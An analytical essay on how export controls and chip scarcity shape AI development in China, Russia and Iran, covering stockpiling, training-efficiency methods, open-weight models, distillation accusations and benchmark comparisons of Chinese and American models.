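Companies order chips early when they expect a restriction. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about $1 billion of A800s for delivery that year. BIS restricted the A800 two months later. The companies had been right to hurry, but the new rule also threatened the $4 billion of chips that Nvidia had yet to deliver. Slow rulemaking gives buyers more time to order. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticizes US officials for taking months to act,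 despite warnings, on chips well suited to running models.

A stockpile lets a company carry on as before for a short time. If its needs grow 2.5-fold a year, like the world market, a stock equal to last year's purchases lasts less than five months. The chips also become outdated. At the rate of improvement Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's 16-bit arithmetic, a three-year-old chip is less than a quarter as fast as the newest one.

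### Rationing by price or by the state

Once stocks run low, the chips go to whoever pays most. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese companies by about 60%. It also cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. If American companies paid no such premium, Chinese companies could buy less than a sixth as much compute as American ones (1 ÷ 4 ÷ 1.6), compared with a quarter as much for the same money without the premium.

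On these figures, a lack of money explains more of the gap than the higher price does, although Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, blames both export controls and limited capital for the shortage at Chinese startups. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

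Governments can overrule the market, as Beijing did when it limited imports of Nvidia's H200. Rationing by price favors ByteDance over a startup with a better idea, while state rationing favors whatever officials consider important. Neither increases the supply of chips, and if the government subsidizes the rent of scarce chips, much of the subsidy may go to higher rents.

### Joining many weaker chips

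A company can make up for slow chips by using more of them. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix did about 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's 72-GPU system but drew 3.9 times the power, so each calculation took about 2.3 times as much electricity.

The extra electricity is cheap compared with renting chips. Huawei's Horinger data center needs about 1.25 kilowatts more per H100-equivalent than Colossus 2. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that adds about $880 a year, while renting an H100 at $2 an hour costs about $17,500 a year.

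Reliability is a bigger problem. If each chip runs for an average of 50,000 hours before a fault, a cluster of 10,000 chips will have a fault about every five hours, and a cluster of 30,000 about every 100 minutes. A fault can halt the whole training run until the software restarts it from a saved copy.

### Using fewer bits per number

Developers have usually trained models with 16-bit numbers. Switching to 8 bits halves the memory those numbers need and the data the chips have to move. It also doubles the speed on chips designed for 8-bit arithmetic.

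An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so rounding errors build up. To limit these errors in its V3 model, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale and added up the results at higher precision. It reported that in tests on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run.

A finished model can usually run at even lower precision. V3's 671 billion parameters take up 1.34 terabytes at 16 bits each, which requires three servers with eight H100s each. At 4 bits, they fit in one server. The answers may get somewhat worse, so developers have to test each compressed version. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that people now run compressed versions of smaller models on ordinary consumer hardware.

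Older chips gain less from low precision. Nvidia's A100 has no circuits for the 8-bit floating-point numbers DeepSeek used in training, so on an A100 the format saves memory but doesn't speed up arithmetic.

### Designing models that need less computation

DeepSeek has published unusually detailed figures on how it saves computation. Its models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

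| Method | How it works | Published result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (V3, 2024) | Each token passes through only some of the model's parameters | 37 billion of 671 billion parameters used per token | All the parameters must still fit in memory |
| Compressed attention memory (V2, 2024) | The model keeps a short summary of each earlier token | 93.3% less of this memory than DeepSeek's earlier 67-billion-parameter model | Extra arithmetic to use the summaries |
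| Sparse attention (V3.2-Exp, 2025) | Each token consults at most 2,048 earlier tokens | DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half | The model may skip something relevant |

The first method saves the most in training. A common estimate of the operations in a training run is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10²⁴. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as many operations, but that figure overstates the saving because such a model would probably also have been better. A fairer comparison is DeepSeek's own, in which V2 cost 42.5% less to train than the company's earlier conventional model and performed better.

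Attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, takes a lot of computation in long documents. In a text of 128,000 tokens, the model normally compares the last token with all the others, but with sparse attention it compares it with only about one in 63. Total computation falls by less than this ratio suggests, because a lighter calculation still has to scan the whole text to choose those tokens.

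DeepSeek calculated its best-known figure, the $5.6 million cost of training V3, by multiplying 2.79 million GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and failed attempts.

### Building on models that others have released

An economy short of compute can use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt, instead of training its own. Many developers publish such models, and most of the developers at the leading edge are Chinese. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. A country that uses open-weight models needs chips only to adapt and run them.

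A country that relies on open-weight models still depends on foreign developers for the next version. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that running a model cheaply does not give a country the ability to train one suited to its own language and institutions. A developer can also stop publishing its weights, although it can't take back copies already downloaded.

Closed models are easier to withdraw than open-weight ones. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that the US government told Anthropic in June 2026 to get licenses before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as a hedge against such decisions, but warn that this hedge is more politically exposed than people assume.

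Developers can also train their own model on a closed model's answers, a practice called distillation. In September 2026, three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of buying bulk subscriptions to American models for this purpose. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the agencies also claimed distillation let DeepSeek understate its training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". If the accusations are true, Chinese models seem efficient partly because they rely on computation that American companies paid for.

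### Russia and Iran

Russia's largest known AI machines date from before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The internet company Yandex had three, with about 3,800 A100s in total, and the state-controlled bank Sber had two, with about 2,000 A100s and older GPUs. Together, the five have the computing power of fewer than 2,000 H100s, or about 2% of Horinger's. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said in 2023 that GPUs were the hardest hardware for Russia to replace.

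Russia probably has more than that now. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months. If each held eight H100s, those shipments alone had several times the computing power of the five older machines. Nobody has published a reliable total or a list of who received the servers.

Yandex and Sber use their own machines and rent some capacity to other companies. Smaller Russian developers therefore depend on those two or on foreign models. T-Bank, a large online bank, adapted its models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Yandex also started from Qwen's weights for one of its main models in 2025. Sber trained its largest GigaChat model from scratch but used DeepSeek's published design.

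Iran has been under American sanctions far longer, and its known resources are tiny. Its Simorgh supercomputer, built for general scientific work at a university in Tehran, opened in 2021 with a stated speed of 0.56 petaflops (560 trillion operations a second). If that figure is for the 64-bit precision normal for supercomputers, one server with eight H100s is about as fast. There is no reliable public count of Iran's AI chips, and the war of 2026 makes older information less useful.

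Iranian developers mostly adapt small foreign models. The University of Tehran's PersianMind uses Meta's Llama 2, and the Iranian company Part built its Dorna model on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. A model that size takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. In March 2025, Iranian officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform that relied on open-source software and was supposed to keep working if the country lost its internet connection.

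### China's shortage

China is in a very different position, with perhaps 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but its developers still complain of a shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research on its next models.

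The Chinese government has tried to help by guiding where data centers are built and subsidizing their use. Since 2022, a national program has steered data centers to western provinces with plenty of electricity. Cities also give companies vouchers toward renting compute, and Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 4,800 H100s for a year, which could help some startups but would hardly affect the national shortage. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers using Chinese chips, which offsets much of the extra electricity cost of using weaker chips.

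Public support has also been wasteful. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that as much as 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. Local governments and investors with little experience of what AI developers needed had built data centers. A country can therefore have idle chips and still be short of compute if the idle chips are too slow, too scattered or too hard to program.

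### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

The best recent measurements put the leading Chinese models about four to eight months behind the leading American ones, counting only models that companies have released. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. These are some of its results:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
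|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

How far V4 appears to trail American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 was level with American models only two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them. By CAISI's combined score, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times as high as V4's.

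Percentages are a poor way to express the gap between US and Chinese AI models, because two models that both score over 95% on an easy test can be far apart on a hard one. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's June 2026 estimate of 6%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap has closed "almost completely". Yet GPT-5.5 and V4 differ by 3 points on SMT 2025 and 34 on PortBench.

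China's position improved after V4. In July, the Beijing startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) estimated that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier on Epoch AI's index, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives more weight to coding and everyday office work. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, and never by less than four.

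Those figures measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. China may take longer to reach today's American level. In July, scaling01 expected Moonshot and its rival Z.ai to match Mythos Preview around the end of the year, nearly nine months after Anthropic announced it in April. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released.

By late October, the successor Kimi K3.1 Pro was fourth on the Artificial Analysis index with 55 points, three points behind the best American model (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). On Artificial Analysis's separate cybersecurity index, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came second, completing 57% of the tasks.

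A government test in July had shown a much larger gap in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 gained full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5. DeepSeek's later model may be better at hacking. The two institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards, and a test of the models as sold could show a smaller gap because the American ones refuse more requests.

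### Training a model and serving many users

A country can nearly catch up in training models while remaining far behind in running them for users. A developer trains a model once, but every request uses more compute. V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token. If ten million people had coding agents running on V3, and each agent processed 100,000 tokens a day, 46 days of use would take as much computation as V3's final training run.

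Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States leads China by only a few months in research but by about nine to one in compute, a gap that would take China years to close. If China used half its compute for research, the United States could match that amount and still have 17 times as much left as China for running models (8.5 ÷ 0.5). In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang gives a lower estimate of the compute ratio, roughly seven to one, and puts American developers six to nine months ahead.

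RAND similarly concludes that controls can hold back a whole AI industry more easily than they can stop a single training run. China can gather its best chips for one good model, but that leaves fewer for other developers and for ordinary users. The effect should grow as more people use AI agents, which consume far more tokens than chatbots.

Open weights partly solve the problem of having too little compute to serve users abroad. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) points out that American computing infrastructure gives Chinese models a way to spread. The developers don't have to provide the chips, though the cloud company may keep most of the revenue. This doesn't help users in China, who still need chips at home or a service that runs abroad.

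### Does scarcity breed efficiency?

Brendan Burke, a chip analyst at the research firm Futurum, told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers found more efficient forms of attention "because they had less compute to work with", while American developers initially used more compute on an inefficient method. This is plausible, since DeepSeek had good reason to save GPU-hours and put a great deal of engineering into doing so.

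Many of the ideas DeepSeek used came from researchers with plenty of chips. Google published an influential mixture-of-experts design in 2017 and by 2021 was using the approach to train models with more than a trillion parameters. Nvidia, Arm and Intel proposed the 8-bit number formats in 2022. DeepSeek improved these methods and combined them well, but the general direction was already clear.

American developers are also rapidly becoming more efficient. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic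 efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Anthropic has far more chips than DeepSeek, but like every large AI company in 2026, it is still short of them, so it also benefits from using them more efficiently.

The size of the gap can serve as a rough test. Suppose Chinese and American developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, but the Chinese ones have less compute. Their delay in reaching the same capability would be:

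delay in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in efficiency × yearly growth in training compute)

Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and training compute stays constant, the Chinese developer lags by a little over eight months. If training compute also doubles every year, the lag is six months. Both figures are close to the measured gap, which suggests that Chinese developers are about as efficient as American ones. They may have achieved this through their own ingenuity, published research or distillation, but the calculation can't distinguish between these.

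Direct comparisons give mixed evidence on whether scarcity helps developers use compute more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 100 times as much compute for Grok 3 as DeepSeek did for V3, yet Grok 3 scored only about two points higher than the March 2025 version of V3 on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's Qwen3 of July 2025 also beat OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b by nearly six points with about the same training compute. These results support the idea that scarcity helps. But gpt-oss-120b uses far fewer parameters per token, so it takes less compute to run, and OpenAI may have cared more about that. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models are usually too high. If the same is true of other closed American models, they are more efficient than they look.

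Prices don't clearly show whether Chinese models need less computation either. An executive at the measurement company Larridin told Osmonbekov that Chinese models do "reasonably well" on about 75% of the engineering work it tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American models. But those American models are stronger. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests and more expensive on two, ranging from 53% less to 41% more. Prices also depend on profit margins, so they only loosely reflect how much computation a model needs.

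The cases of Russia and Iran also weaken the claim that scarcity encourages efficient methods. Their developers have much less compute than DeepSeek, but they have mostly adopted foreign models and designs. Scarcity seems to encourage efficient methods only where developers also have talent, money and enough chips to experiment, and otherwise it mainly prevents them from trying.

Efficient methods don't remove the advantage of having more chips. If a published method doubles what every chip can do, a nine-to-one lead remains nine to one. China would gain on the United States only if it kept the method secret or if the method worked better on weak chips. But efficient methods do help a country with less compute reach a fixed threshold. If a dangerous capability needs a certain amount of compute today, a sixfold improvement in efficiency by next year would put it within reach of a country with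 a sixth of that amount.

To separate the effect of scarcity from the general trend, researchers would need to know how much compute developers used to reach the same score in successive years, including their experiments. They could then calculate:

(yearly improvement at developers short of chips) ÷ (yearly improvement at developers with plenty)

If efficiency improved eightfold a year at Chinese developers short of chips and sixfold at developers with plenty, scarcity could explain at most a factor of 1.33 a year. The comparison should start before the export controls of October 2022, because the Chinese developers may already have been improving faster. It should also include American startups with few chips, to show whether a small budget has the same effect as an export control. Researchers would have to exclude models trained on other models' answers, or at least know how much each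 developer had used such answers.

Changes in supply would offer another test of whether scarcity drives efficiency. ByteDance and Tencent received some H200s in 2026, while many Chinese startups probably got none. If scarcity matters, the startups' methods should now improve faster than those of the two large companies. If all keep improving at the same pace, the general trend is the better explanation.
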